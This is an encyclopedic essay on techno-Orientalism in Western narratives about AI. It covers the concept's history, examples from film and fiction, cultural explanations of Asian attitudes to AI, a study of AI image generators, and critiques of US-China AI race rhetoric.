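# Techno-Orientalism in Western narratives about artificial intelligence

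## What techno-Orientalism means

Techno-Orientalism is the habit of picturing Asia as a place of extreme technology and Asians as machine-like. The British media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins introduced the term in 1992, when Japanese electronics and money alarmed many people in Europe and America. Other critics have since applied it to pulp novels, war propaganda, photographs of Chinese factories and, more recently, talk about artificial intelligence.

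"Techno-Orientalism" is usually an accusation, but people use it to mean different things. They may mean that a description of Asia is false, that it is racialised (it treats some trait as belonging to people by descent), or that it does harm. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a description can be false without involving any racial idea, and a racialised description can contain a true fact.

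### Orientalism and the Yellow Peril

The second half of the word comes from Edward Said, the Palestinian-American literary critic who published *Orientalism* in 1978. Said argued that Western scholars, writers and officials had defined a modern West by setting it against an East they pictured as backward, passive and exotic, and that this contrast helped to justify Western rule. Colonisers could admit that Egypt, India and China had once achieved great things, but according to *Genealogía del Tecno-Orientalismo* (Lozano Méndez, 2009), they insisted that these societies had since stalled, lagged behind European science and lived under despots.

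*Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) stresses that Said described a system for producing knowledge about the East, and that the boundaries of this system change as power shifts. Because the theory is not a fixed list of stereotypes, it isn't limited to supposed backwardness. It can also include an Orientalism in which Asia is ahead and people fear Tokyo.

The Yellow Peril is the older Western fear that people from East Asia will invade, outnumber or rule the West. This fear can rest on numbers alone, without technology. In Jack London's story "The Unparalleled Invasion" (1910), the threat is the size of China's population, although the Asian invaders in H. G. Wells's earlier *The War in the Air* (1908) have aircraft. *Articulating Asia in SF* (Ho, 2017) reports Kenneth Hough's argument that both stories belong to the aftershock of Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05. The scholar Kerry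 McInerney calls the fear's return in talk of an AI arms race the "Yellow Techno-Peril".

Techno-Orientalism differs from older Orientalism and Yellow Peril stories in the role it gives technology. The Orientalists Said described saw Asia's lack of technology as a sign that it belonged to the past. In Yellow Peril stories, technology is at most a weapon. Techno-Orientalists see it as a clue to character, and assume that Asian people are good with machines because they are a bit like machines themselves.

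### The Japan panic

The term dates from 1992, when Morley and Robins published the article *Techno-orientalism* in the journal *New Formations*. Writers often give 1995 instead, the year of Morley and Robins's book *Spaces of Identity*, which includes a chapter called "Techno-Orientalism: Japan Panic". Roh, Huang and Niu, in *Technologizing Orientalism*, the introduction to a 2015 essay collection, state that a definition was first published in *Spaces of Identity*. Ho and Lozano Méndez both give 1992 in their notes, and Lozano Méndez adds that the term got more attention after the 1995 book.

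The panic began before either date. Japan overtook West Germany in 1968 to become the world's second-largest economy. In 1971 the US Secretary of Commerce, Maurice Stans, reportedly warned that the Japanese were "still fighting the war". Two decades later the French prime minister, Édith Cresson, compared the Japanese to ants, a remark that Lozano Méndez counts among the plainest recorded examples of techno-Orientalism.

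Looking back on the argument, Morley explains that a trade rival provoked this sort of talk because Europeans and Americans had long equated "West" with "modern" and "East" with "pre-modern". Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong, South Korea and Singapore no longer fit that division. Ironically, Westerners had presented modern industry and science as universal, good for any society that adopted them. Japan adopted them so successfully that modernity no longer distinguished the West from everyone else.

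Morley and Robins compress the resulting fear into a syllogism:

1. The future is technological.
2. Technology has become Japanese.
3. Therefore the future is Japanese.

They offer this as a reconstruction of what frightened people, and they distance themselves from it with the word "suggest". The argument fails because "Japanese" changes meaning between the second line and the third. In the second line it means that companies in Japan make the best televisions and chips. In the third it has to mean that life itself will become Japanese, or that Japan will run it. Sony's market share does not show that either will happen. The third line follows from the second only for someone who already believes that a device carries its maker's national character inside it, and the Orientalism is in that unstated belief.

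The belief that Japan leads in technology also outlasted the facts that once supported it. An article from Durham University on Japan's attachment to the fax machine describes a country that was slow to digitise while the public still saw it as high-tech. But holding this belief does not make someone a techno-Orientalist. Lozano Méndez (2009) expressed it too, in *Corrientes Contemporáneas y diversificación del Tecno-Orientalismo*, during a long attack on the stereotype. The belief may have been mistaken, but it was not racial.

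### Too much technology and too little

Roh, Huang and Niu gave the field its standard definition of techno-Orientalism, which is "imagining Asia and Asians in hypo- or hypertechnological terms", whether in culture or in politics. *Hypo* means too little technology and *hyper* too much. Their first example, Dr. Fu Manchu, the Chinese villain whom the British novelist Sax Rohmer introduced in 1912, fits both terms. In one episode he kidnaps European engineers to strengthen China, which implies that China has none of its own. In another, Rohmer credits him with "all the resources of science, past and present".

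Two chapters of the collection find the same split across American culture in the first half of the twentieth century. Hough describes Americans exaggerating Japan's military technology, inventing some of it, and imagining Japanese soldiers as automatons who form human pyramids to scale walls. In radio serials from the 1920s to the 1940s, Jason Crum finds Asian characters with hardly any technical ability.

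Scholars disagree about whether Fu Manchu is an example of techno-Orientalism. Roh and colleagues treat him as one of the earliest cases. Lozano Méndez thinks that techno-Orientalism did not take hold before the Second World War and was consolidated in the 1970s. On this view, it could not take hold earlier because Westerners regarded Japan as a diligent pupil who could copy Europe but never overtake it. The two positions are closer than they look. Rohmer had the elements in 1912, but the syllogism depends on a public that believes Asia has taken the lead, a belief that came much later.

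Roh and colleagues also distinguish the American image of Japan as a competitor in innovation from that of China as a competitor in labour and production. They say that Japan creates technology but China *is* the technology, meaning that the Chinese workforce itself appears as the machine. Lozano Méndez similarly contrasts two imagined futures, a sterile Japanese one full of artificial intelligences and a dirty, overcrowded Chinese one.

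This division is now dated. In 2015 Roh and colleagues wrote that China lacked a particularly strong reputation for high technology, a claim that would be hard to defend now. UBC Press's catalogue entry for the 2025 sequel, *Techno-Orientalism 2.0*, refers to "the now-dominant China Panic". China has taken the role that Japan played in the 1980s, though the older picture of China as a human factory persists.

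The Japanese critic Toshiya Ueno argued that Japan also helps produce techno-Orientalist images. In an essay for YIDFF, a documentary film festival in Yamagata, he wrote that the West may have invented the Orient, but "the world of information capitalism" invented the Techno-Orient. When Disney dominated mass entertainment, globalisation meant Americanisation. Once Japanese studios were selling animation everywhere, Japan was also successfully exporting images of a futuristic Japan. Ueno compares the result to a two-way mirror. Westerners look at "Japan" and see their own hopes and fears, while Japanese people use the Western picture to understand themselves, which is close to what other scholars call self-Orientalism. Ueno calls the figure in the mirror the "Japanoid" because it corresponds to no actual Japanese person.

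The emphasis on capitalism is a useful correction, but capitalism alone explains too little. West German firms also sold cars and machine tools worldwide, yet few people concluded that the future would be German. The market can explain why the image spread, but explaining why people associated it with Japan still requires older ideas about the East.

### How the image makes people inhuman

Morley and Robins observed that Western stereotypes portrayed the Japanese as having "no feeling, no emotion, no humanity". By then, American employers and politicians had been describing Chinese workers in similar terms for a century. In 1881 John Miller, a senator from California, called them "automatic engines of flesh and blood" and said they had muscles of iron and little sense of heat or cold.

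Such talk starts from the harsh conditions that employers imposed on Chinese workers, who endured them because they had few alternatives. Observers took this endurance as evidence that Chinese workers' bodies needed less than other people's, and left the employers out of the explanation. By 1902 the American Federation of Labor had turned this into a case for excluding Chinese workers. Its pamphlet *Meat vs. Rice* argued, in Roh and colleagues' summary, that the Chinese body did not require the safety, food and shelter that European bodies required.

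Magazine photographs of Chinese factories make a similar omission. Those that Roh and colleagues found in *Time* and *Wired* show workers as cogs in endless identical rows and leave out the foreign company that placed the order.

The worry changes from strength to fakery in the case of the Indian call-centre employee. Staff take Western first names and imitate American speech for American customers. The listener hears someone pretending to be American, and Roh and colleagues liken the effect to the replicants of *Blade Runner*, artificial humans who pass for real ones. This is the weakest part of their argument. The comparison with androids is their own, they cite no customer who made it, and many Americans resented outsourcing because they had lost a job to it.

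In fiction the comparison can become literal, and the Asian character is a machine. Seo-Young Chu, another contributor to the 2015 collection, connects this to the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's term for the unease people feel at a robot that is almost human. Robot builders start with a machine and make something almost human, whereas stereotyping, Chu argues, turns a person into something less than human.

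Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) is the clearest example. Nathan, the head of a technology company, lives with a silent, Japanese-looking servant called Kyoko. He tells a visitor that she understands no English. She cooks, serves, dances and has sex with him. Well into the film, she peels back her skin to reveal that she is an android. The surprise depends on the audience having accepted a mute, obedient Asian woman as a plausible human being. Later Ava, the white-looking main android, covers her mechanical body with skin from another Asian-looking android and escapes. Garland can expose Nathan's fantasy while still making use of it. Nathan, who built Kyoko this way, is the villain, and she helps to kill him, but she never has a line.

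In Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982), white actors play the main replicants, and the Asian imagery is in the setting, a dark and crowded Los Angeles with noodle stalls and neon. Lozano Méndez sees in this setting a fear of overpopulation that Westerners associate with Asians in particular. IIAS (2009), the newsletter of an Asian studies institute, allows that the Asian flavour of such films may instead stand for a cosmopolitan future. The street scenes alone do not show which reading is right. However, apart from one who makes eyes for the replicants, the film's Asian residents have little to do, which counts against the more favourable reading.

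### *The Creator* and a friendly Asia

In Gareth Edwards's *The Creator* (2023), the United States is at war with artificial intelligence, and a country called New Asia shelters it. An American space station fires missiles into river deltas while humans and robots fight side by side to protect an android child. Edwards sides with New Asia. Schneider and Yu (2025), in *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, note that he reverses the killer-AI plot of the *Terminator* films, but they still place the film in the techno-Orientalist tradition.

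They are right, at least on the standard definition, which doesn't require hostility. Edwards portrays Asia as good where the older stereotype made it bad, but he keeps the stereotype's logic. New Asia is hypertechnological, and it merges a whole continent's politics into one attitude. The plot also explains only the American view of AI. Americans turn against AI after a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles, which their government blames on the machines. New Asians get no comparable history and live peacefully with robots among rice fields and temples, as if this came naturally to them.

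Still, it would be silly to equate *The Creator* with a Fu Manchu serial. Viewers who leave the cinema pitying the victims of American missiles have not learned to fear Asians. The film can have racialised premises and still have fairly harmless, even benign, effects.

### What counts against the concept

A concept that covers both too much technology and too little may fit anything. If a novelist gives an Asian character advanced technology, the portrayal is hypertechnological, and if the character has none, it is hypotechnological. The problem gets worse in the 2015 collection, where Warren Liu looks for techno-Orientalism in *The Difference Engine*, a steampunk novel by William Gibson and Bruce Sterling, and argues that the absence of Orientalist images is itself evidence of it. If both kinds of portrayal and the absence of Orientalist images all count as evidence, it is hard to say what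 a novelist could write that would count against the charge.

The defence of the concept is that prejudice really does contradict itself. Morley compared the Western complex about Japan to antisemitism, which has cast Jews as both bankers and revolutionaries and still kept its adherents. Fu Manchu is contradictory in the original stories, not just in scholars' readings of them. This defence seems correct, but it means that the amount of technology in a picture of Asia can never show by itself that the picture is techno-Orientalist.

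Takeo Rivera, who reviewed the collection for the *Journal of Asian Studies*, admired it but found that "techno" changes meaning between chapters. In some it refers to global capitalism, in others to military hardware or to the medium under study, such as a video game. The editors' conclusion adds Heidegger's *techne*, a philosophical term for a way of revealing things. The collection is also inconsistent in its use of "Asia". Ho points out that the editors name India as a target of American anxiety, yet the book has almost nothing on South or Southeast Asia.

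Rivera also asks whether techno-Orientalism, or any Orientalism, can exist without a Western viewer. Roh and colleagues raise the same question. They concede that Japanese accounts of Japan's future, such as the international robot exhibition Tokyo has hosted every two years since 1973, are not always borrowed from the West, but they do not say how to tell which ones are. If Ueno is right about the mirror, the speaker's nationality is not enough to tell, because a Japanese advertiser can repeat the Western image and a Western engineer can describe a Japanese robot soberly.

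### A working test

None of these scholars supplies a rule for judging a single statement. A rough test, which is not theirs, is whether the statement attributes conduct to what Asians *are* or to institutions and incentives. The test does not depend on how much technology is involved or who is speaking, so it avoids the worst of the problems above. Three invented sentences about a Chinese AI laboratory show how it works.

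The sentence "The laboratory gives its models away because it earns its money from cloud services and wants developers to depend on them" passes the test. It would read the same if the company were in Texas, and a reader could check the company's accounts. The explanation may still be wrong, since the laboratory may have other reasons.

The sentence "The laboratory will overtake its rivals because Chinese engineers think like computers and never get tired" is techno-Orientalist, although the speaker probably means it as praise. It makes the same claim as Senator Miller's sentence, more politely. Even if the laboratory does overtake its rivals, as predicted, the explanation is just as racialised.

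The claim "It is a Chinese laboratory, so it will hand its data to the government" is ambiguous under this test until the speaker says more. The speaker may be thinking of Chinese law, which obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, or may be thinking that Chinese people are loyal to China by nature. One way to find out is to ask whether the speaker would say the same of a Brazilian engineer employed by the laboratory, and of a Chinese engineer who had left it for a job in Toronto. Someone who would say it only of the Brazilian engineer is talking about an institution, while someone who would say it only of the Chinese engineer is talking about ancestry.

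The test works better on words than on images. In 2010 an American lobby group, Citizens Against Government Waste, released an advertisement set in Beijing in 2030, in which a Chinese professor explains to a hall of students why the United States fell. The professor blames stimulus spending, health care reform and debt, which are all policies, so the script passes easily. But the professor then smiles into the camera and says of the Americans that "now they work for us", and the students, tablets in their laps, laugh. The echo of Fu Manchu that Roh and colleagues hear in the advertisement comes almost entirely from the staging.

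The word "culture" is even harder to pin down, because a speaker can slide between two senses of it without noticing. It can mean habits that people learn, argue over and drop, in which case it belongs with institutions, or it can be a polite name for a character that a whole people supposedly cannot help having.

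## Explaining Asian attitudes to AI by ancient culture

Writers often cite religion to explain why people in East Asia seem calmer about AI than Europeans or Americans. They argue that Shinto, Daoism, Buddhism and Confucianism never sharply separated human beings from everything else, so a thinking machine is less shocking. Many people in Asia also make this argument, and most of its proponents mean it as a compliment. It also resembles the old contrast between East and West, except that it now favors the East.

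### The argument from philosophy

The Noema magazine essay *Uncanny Valets* sets out the usual reasoning. Western thinkers separated mind from body and humans from animals, and justified human dominance by traits that only humans supposedly had, such as a soul or free will. A machine with a mind of its own therefore looks like a rival. People raised to believe that an animal or a place can have a spirit have less reason to deny one to a machine.

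Bing Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* explains more carefully why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed by AI than Western ones. Song directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. In classical Chinese thought, humans belong to a trinity of heaven, earth and man, and they flourish by following nature's laws. Buddhists count humans as one of many kinds of sentient being. Daoist teaching includes many immortals, so a digital being could be another superior creature. The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, treats constant change as normal, which makes an uncertain future less frightening. Confucianism, Buddhism and Daoism all stress self-cultivation, and many Chinese philosophers conclude that people should work on their own morals before worrying about those of machines.

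Song reports several facts that count against a simple cultural explanation. Confucian scholars are the most alarmed, because care robots threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics. The human-centred outlook that the old texts reject is widespread in industrialising China. And many Chinese philosophers are calm because they doubt that machines will surpass human intelligence, a forecast about technology that people from any culture could share.

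The bigger difficulty is that the ideal of harmony with nature can support either welcoming AI or suppressing it. Song reports that many philosophers in China argue that humans should live in harmony with nature and that, because AI is not natural, people should restrain it and sometimes suppress it. The ideal therefore does not explain why someone welcomes AI.

The classical texts are just as divided. *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (Greenspan, Konior and colleagues, 2025), a book on China and AI, notes that early practitioners of the schools Song draws on often rebuked machines. The *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, warns the righteous to leave "clever machines" alone. Yet its story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox without effort by following the hollows in its body, has been read in modern times as a forerunner of machine learning. The Mohists, a rival school, defended invention against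 the Confucian ideal of passing on what the ancients knew. According to *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to the same book, tales of mechanical birds that spied on enemies were already provoking fears of uncontrollable destruction in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). Europeans were divided too. Many Christians bought cameras, although one nineteenth-century German critic called photography blasphemous.

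Anyone who explains a modern attitude by an ancient text also needs to explain how the text came to influence that attitude. A workshop report, the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, refers to "sticky" cultural components that survived 150 years of imported thought. That is possible, since parents and schools pass ideas on, but calling the components "sticky" is not evidence that they survived. Supporting the explanation would require evidence that people who absorbed more of these ideas are calmer about AI than neighbours who absorbed less.

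### Confucius and "docility"

The same kind of explanation can be hostile. In 2019 Craig Smith, an American journalist who runs the media company Eye on AI, wrote that China's advantage in AI might go back to Confucius. Smith argued that Confucian thought discouraged individualism and supported a strong central authority, which gave the government "virtual carte blanche in the collection and use of data". He added that Chinese citizens may grumble, but they accept controls on their liberties "with a docility that surprises Western observers".

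Smith may be partly right, since the Chinese state faces fewer legal limits on surveillance than most democratic governments do, but the law alone would have supported that point. The claim that Chinese people are docile is racialised. Smith attributes a single temperament to more than a billion people and traces it to the fifth century BC, without mentioning that Chinese citizens can be imprisoned for protesting against state controls. Nineteenth-century American observers similarly described Chinese workers as docile without mentioning the role of their employers.

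A Confucian heritage is also a poor predictor of obedience. South Korea has this heritage, and since 2017 two of its presidents have been removed from office after mass protests.

Song and Smith both start with ancient philosophy and end with AI, but they differ in subject as well as tone. Song mostly describes philosophers who have read the texts, disagree about them and can give their reasons, whereas Smith describes a population that supposedly behaves as the texts require, whether or not anyone has read them. Because Song's claims are about learned ideas, they belong with institutions under the working test.

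But Song begins with "some Chinese philosophers" and later generalizes to "the Chinese", explaining that they are less alarmed because of "the culture's high level of acceptance of uncertainty and change". The broader claim needs much more evidence. Like Smith's claim, it explains a whole people's attitude by their culture, though it is kinder to them.

### *Imagining AI* and the role of the state

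The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge tried to find out more systematically how different regions picture AI through its Global AI Narratives project, which ran from 2018 to 2022. The project's funders included the ethics unit of the AI company DeepMind. The project led to *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who had earlier edited *AI Narratives* (2020) with Sarah Dillon. Seven of the 25 chapters in *Imagining AI* concern East and Southeast Asia, with four on China (including one by Song) and one each on Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

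The chapters on South Korea and Singapore focus more on government than on religion. So Young Kim analyses South Korean policy as "developmentalism", the doctrine that the state should direct technology towards national economic growth. *Traveling AI‐essentialism and national AI strategies* (Jongheon Kim, 2023) traces a similar "technological developmentalism" through twentieth-century Korea and compares it with France, where the corresponding theme was "the American challenge", a fear of falling behind American companies. Korean officials long promoted information technology as a source of economic growth, and in the early years of AI policy they worried more about stifling the industry than about the harm it might do. Officials with these priorities have a reason to welcome AI whether or not they believe in spirits.

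Cheryl Julia Lee and Graham Matthews discuss Singapore under the headings of intelligent infrastructure and "humans as resources". An essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, gives the political background. Since independence, Singapore's leaders have described the country as permanently vulnerable and its population as its "only natural resource". From the 1980s they promoted it as an "intelligent island" while trying to move the economy from manufacturing into advanced services. Economic policy can explain why this campaign began in the 1980s. Confucianism cannot explain that timing, although a writer could cite it here too because most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent.

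*Imagining AI* is arranged by region, which seems awkward for a book that opposes stereotypes. But Hollywood dominates the way English speakers picture AI, and a chapter on Chile or Singapore at least introduces them to other stories. According to the publisher's description, the contributors study encounters between local and Western narratives, an approach that doesn't treat cultures as isolated from each other.

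A reader can easily mistake a chapter for a national character sketch. The risk is small when the chapter covers one writer, such as the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. It is larger when a chapter follows AI in Chinese science fiction from the Spring and Autumn period, which began in the eighth century BCE, to the era of Deng Xiaoping, because covering that span presupposes one continuous tradition. Sorting chapters by country is harmless if they explain attitudes to AI by something like the role of a ministry or a film industry, but it becomes cultural essentialism if they rely on the country's supposed character. By that standard, the Korean and Singaporean chapters are safer than the Chinese philosophical ones. Arranging the chapters by how AI is used, with Japanese care robots next to European ones, might have helped.

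### Japanese robots with "heart"

Japan is the usual example of a culture at ease with machines. Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White's chapter on Japan in *Imagining AI* is about engineers who want to build robots with *kokoro*, or heart. Gray (2026), in a thesis on Japanese robotics, summarises their finding as that Japanese engineering has put heart before cognition, and that doing so has been a political way of marking Japan as different.

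White and Katsuno (2022), in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, compare two fields. One, affective computing, developed in North America and Europe after Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in 1995. Picard wanted computers to recognise emotions, express them and perhaps have them. To recognise an emotion, a program needs a definition it can compute, and many engineers took theirs from the psychologist Paul Ekman. Ekman held that six basic emotions appear in the same facial expressions everywhere, and he and Wallace Friesen developed a manual that breaks those expressions into numbered movements. His theory spread among engineers partly because it was easy to program. Critics such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett object that a person's facial expression may not match what they feel.

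*Kansei* engineering is older. Mitsuo Nagamachi of Hiroshima University began it in 1970 as "emotional engineering" and gave it its present name in 1988, using a word that roughly means sensibility. Its practitioners try to turn customers' feelings about a product into design features. They also measure the body, and in the 1990s they built devices that tracked stress through saliva and skin temperature. Their aim, though, was to make people comfortable. They came to define feeling as something that arises between a person, an object and a setting, and one of them wrote that culture nurtures it.

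White and Katsuno challenge the contrast between a universal, analytic West and a particular, relational East. *Kansei* began as a translation of the English word "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*, a term from Kant's theory of knowledge. Ekman's theory, meanwhile, influenced the Japanese robots Pepper, Palro and AIBO. Eastern and Western elements are hard to separate in LOVOT, a furry robot about the weight of a baby. It has hardware for reading facial expressions, in Ekman's tradition, along with a warm body and a nose that vibrates when someone presses it, and it won the top prize in a *kansei* society's award for cuteness.

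One step in their argument is weak. They suggest that Japanese researchers linked intelligence to emotion, and so to having a body, because Japanese words for intelligence and mind refer to the heart as well as the brain. This is an argument from national vocabulary, the kind of explanation they want to get beyond. English also links the heart to memory, as in "learn by heart", and the Australian roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for decades that intelligence needs a body.

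The fields do differ, and culture can help explain the differences without being ancient. Engineers in Hiroshima trained students, founded a society and gave prizes, and in 1991 the Japanese government launched a national project to measure human sensation. Efforts like these can sustain design habits in a country even if the habits don't date from antiquity.

### What surveys can explain

Surveys show a large gap between Chinese and American attitudes to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, which did not include China, asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Americans and Italians were the most likely to be more concerned,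 at 50 per cent, and South Koreans were the least likely, at 16 per cent. The Japanese figure fell in between. Most South Koreans were about equally concerned and excited, so their low figure does not mean that they are enthusiastic about AI.

These results fit the cultural explanation badly. If Shinto and friendly robots made people relaxed about AI, Japan should have been the least concerned country in Pew's survey. Instead it was South Korea, which has more Christians than Buddhists. In the Ipsos poll, Indonesia came just behind China, at 80 per cent, and Thailand followed with 77 per cent, although the three countries do not share a theology. Thailand is Buddhist, while most Indonesians are Muslims, whose religion, like Christianity, teaches that one God created human beings and gave them a special place.

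Attitudes to AI also change faster than ancient cultures do. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023. American Christianity changed little between those surveys, but ChatGPT was released.

Economic growth looks like a better explanation, though a loose one. Many adults in China, Indonesia and South Korea have watched incomes multiply as new technology arrived, while Japan's economy stagnated after 1990. Trust in government may also matter, because people who expect officials to control dangerous uses of AI have less to fear. That could explain attitudes in China, but Chinese respondents may be guarded with pollsters, and South Koreans are not known for trusting their leaders. Ipsos's online samples in China and Indonesia also lean towards urban, educated and well-off people, who may have more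 to gain from AI than others in those countries.

A good way to test whether ancient culture explains Asian attitudes to AI would be to compare people within one country. Comparing countries cannot settle the question because they differ in too many ways at once. If Buddhism reduces fear of AI, Korean Buddhists should fear it less than Korean Christians of the same age, income and education. A clear difference would be good evidence for the cultural explanation, but I expect a small one at most.

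### When Asians use the image themselves

The cultural explanation is weak but still popular in Japan, where it is useful to roboticists. Sabanovic (2014) observes that they explicitly invoke Japanese culture in their technical work. The roboticists in Gray's thesis spoke of Shinto spirits, Buddhist compassion and the friendly robots of popular fiction. Gray treats these remarks as a vocabulary engineers use to justify their work, not as proof of a single Japanese worldview. That seems right, because an engineer's sincere feeling that Shinto shaped a design may not explain why a company paid for it.

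Zhang (2023), in *How Does Culture Travel*, describes the supposed cultural ancestry of Japan's social robots as the joint work of the state, roboticists and consumers. *Agency, Politics, and Ideology in the Histories of Japanese Robotics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more bluntly that histories crediting Japanese robotics to a special feeling for non-human beings were constructed to serve conservative rhetoric, though they can appeal to readers who want a less American history of technology. An interview between White and the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson discusses a related claim from Robertson's book on Japanese robots, that the machines reflect the priorities of the state and of companies.

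This is self-Orientalism, the use of Orientalist images by Asians to describe themselves. The *kansei* researchers disagreed about it. Some left *kansei* untranslated in English, which disappointed colleagues who thought this made an ordinary idea look mysteriously Japanese. White and Katsuno also met researchers who contrasted Japanese heart with Western rationality, much as a European Orientalist might have done, but who favored the Japanese side.

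The pattern predates the current interest in AI. Kumiko Sato (2004), in *How Information Technology Has (Not) Changed Feminism and Japanism*, connects the Japanese reception of cyberpunk, the science fiction of hackers and neon cities, with "Japanism", the long-standing belief that Japan is unique. American novelists had imagined Japan as the future, and Japanese critics could take that as confirmation of this belief.

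Sinofuturism is the Chinese counterpart, although much of it comes from outside China. The term began with the Scottish musician Kode9 and refers to the idea that China is where the future is already happening. Lawrence Lek, a London-based artist of Malaysian Chinese descent, made it famous with the video essay *Sinofuturism (1839–2046 AD)*. Instead of denying seven stereotypes of Chinese life (computing, copying, gaming, studying, addiction, labour and gambling), Lek adopts them as a programme for the future. The scholar Virginia Conn reads this as satire that reclaims the stereotypes. Gabriele de Seta is more suspicious of Sinofuturism in general, and argues that it still places Chinese people in a different time from the observer, though in the future instead of the past, where older Orientalists put them.

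Both readings can be right, because the effect depends on the audience. A viewer who knows the stereotypes will see the joke, but one who believes them may learn new ones. A government brochure about harmony between humans and robots is different because it is meant seriously. Greenspan and colleagues warn that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions. The claims may still be true, but the warning is a reason to check who funds the material that makes them.

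### Costumes and temples in AI-generated images

AI image generators also use traditional imagery when depicting Asia. In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhilong Zhao and Yindi Liu gave GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and NanoBanana plain prompts such as "women in China". The prompts covered eleven concepts, including festivals, students and cities, in twelve countries. Each generator produced one image per concept for each country, for a total of 396. Four other AI models then coded the images, and two human experts checked 67 of them.

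Images of "Eastern" countries contained an average of 4.02 cultural symbols, such as ethnic clothing and religious buildings, against 2.87 for Western countries. Flags were much more prominent in the Western images, scoring 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 0.16 in the "Eastern" ones. The label "Eastern" is used loosely here and covers Brazil, Russia and Egypt as well as China, India, Japan and South Korea.

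Zhao and Liu combined their measures into an index from −1 to +1. A high score means the images emphasise flags and political institutions, and a low score means they emphasise tradition.

| Country | Cultural symbols per image | Flag prominence (0–4) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.92 | 2.13 | +0.170 |
| United Kingdom | 3.17 | 1.84 | +0.024 |
| Australia | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.241 |
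| France | 3.73 | 0.32 | −0.437 |
| South Korea | 3.43 | 0.16 | −0.484 |
| Germany | 3.55 | 0.20 | −0.488 |
| China | 4.21 | 0.02 | −0.557 |
| Japan | 4.54 | 0.02 | −0.580 |

France and Germany score similarly to South Korea, and Zhao and Liu conclude that "English-language centrism" has replaced the old division between West and East. The evidence for this is thin. Australia is English-speaking but scores well below zero, so the theory rests on only two countries. The index also counts flags twice, treating their presence as a sign of sovereignty and their absence as a sign of exoticism, although a picture of a French street isn't exotic just because it lacks a flag. Flags alone account for about half the gap between the United States and France.

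Some of the statistics look stronger than they are. The study has only 36 images of festivals, but its festival comparison uses 144 observations, the number that would result from counting each of the four AI coders' ratings separately. The difference in cultural symbols is better supported because it remains significant when each country counts only once.

The image generators mostly reproduced the older Orientalism, which depicts Asia as a place of costumes and temples. Japan, the supposed homeland of robots, had more cultural symbols per image than any other country except Egypt. Pictures of cities showed almost no gap between East and West, but the coders had no category for robots, screens or neon, so a Tokyo that looked like *Blade Runner* would have counted only as modern. Prompts about the future, such as "a city in Japan in 2050", would be a better test for techno-Orientalism.

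## Does techno-Orientalism shape talk of a US–China AI race?

A Google search for "AI arms race" gave fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018, according to figures that Kerry McInerney cites in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024). Between those dates, the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American executives and politicians started to talk about beating China. Critics soon objected that this talk would make AI more dangerous, and McInerney argues that it is also racialised.

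### From Huntington to the Yellow Techno-Peril

McInerney begins by claiming that Americans present the AI race as a contest between civilisations. The idea comes from Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist who argued in 1993 that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures. Huntington wrote that a communist can become a liberal, but in a clash of civilisations the question is "what are you?", and nobody can change the answer. He expected such conflicts to be more violent and harder to settle, though he didn't think they were inevitable.

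McInerney finds this outlook among powerful people. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, called the rivalry with China a "value competition". Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted AI to follow American values instead of Chinese ones, and said as an example that "we don't believe in discrimination". McInerney finds this ironic given the country's history of slavery. In 2023 Richard Moore, a three-star Air Force general, suggested that religion made the American military's approach to AI more ethical. "Our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass," Moore said, adding that not everybody does. McInerney also cites Craig Smith's remarks about Confucius and docility.

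Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal help explain why Americans might take a technological challenge personally. In their chapter on the United States, they trace the country's devotion to technology to the "ideological needs of settler colonialism". Settlers could point to their machines as proof that they deserved the land they took. For people who think this way, a rival with better machines threatens that justification as well as their exports.

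McInerney argues that talk of an AI race reuses the images of the Japan panic. Commentators again describe an Asian country as devious and about to take the future away from the West. The hostility is greater this time because China, unlike Japan, is neither a democracy nor a military ally, and techno-Orientalism merges with the older fear of invasion to form what McInerney calls the Yellow Techno-Peril.

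McInerney thinks this makes cooperation look impossible. If two civilisations are opposed by nature and only one can win, a treaty on AI safety seems naive. But Americans and Soviets also considered their systems irreconcilable, and they still signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. The belief that only one side can win is probably the bigger obstacle, and people can believe that about any opponent, even one who resembles them.

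### Eight Google alerts

McInerney gathered the material in 2022 and 2023 while tracking rhetoric about an AI race for the AI Now Institute. She set up eight daily Google alerts, skimmed the headlines, and analysed the language of the relevant articles, most of which were American. She was studying the assumptions built into the coverage, so she did not try to establish whether any particular speaker was racist.

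This method can show that senior people used civilisational language and how that language works, but not how common it is, because McInerney gives no frequencies. It also lacks a comparison group. Seven of the eight alerts named both China and the United States, so they were unlikely to collect articles about French or Russian AI, in which Americans might have said much the same about their values. McInerney also states that the article does not analyse how China uses AI, so it cannot settle whether the alarming descriptions are accurate.

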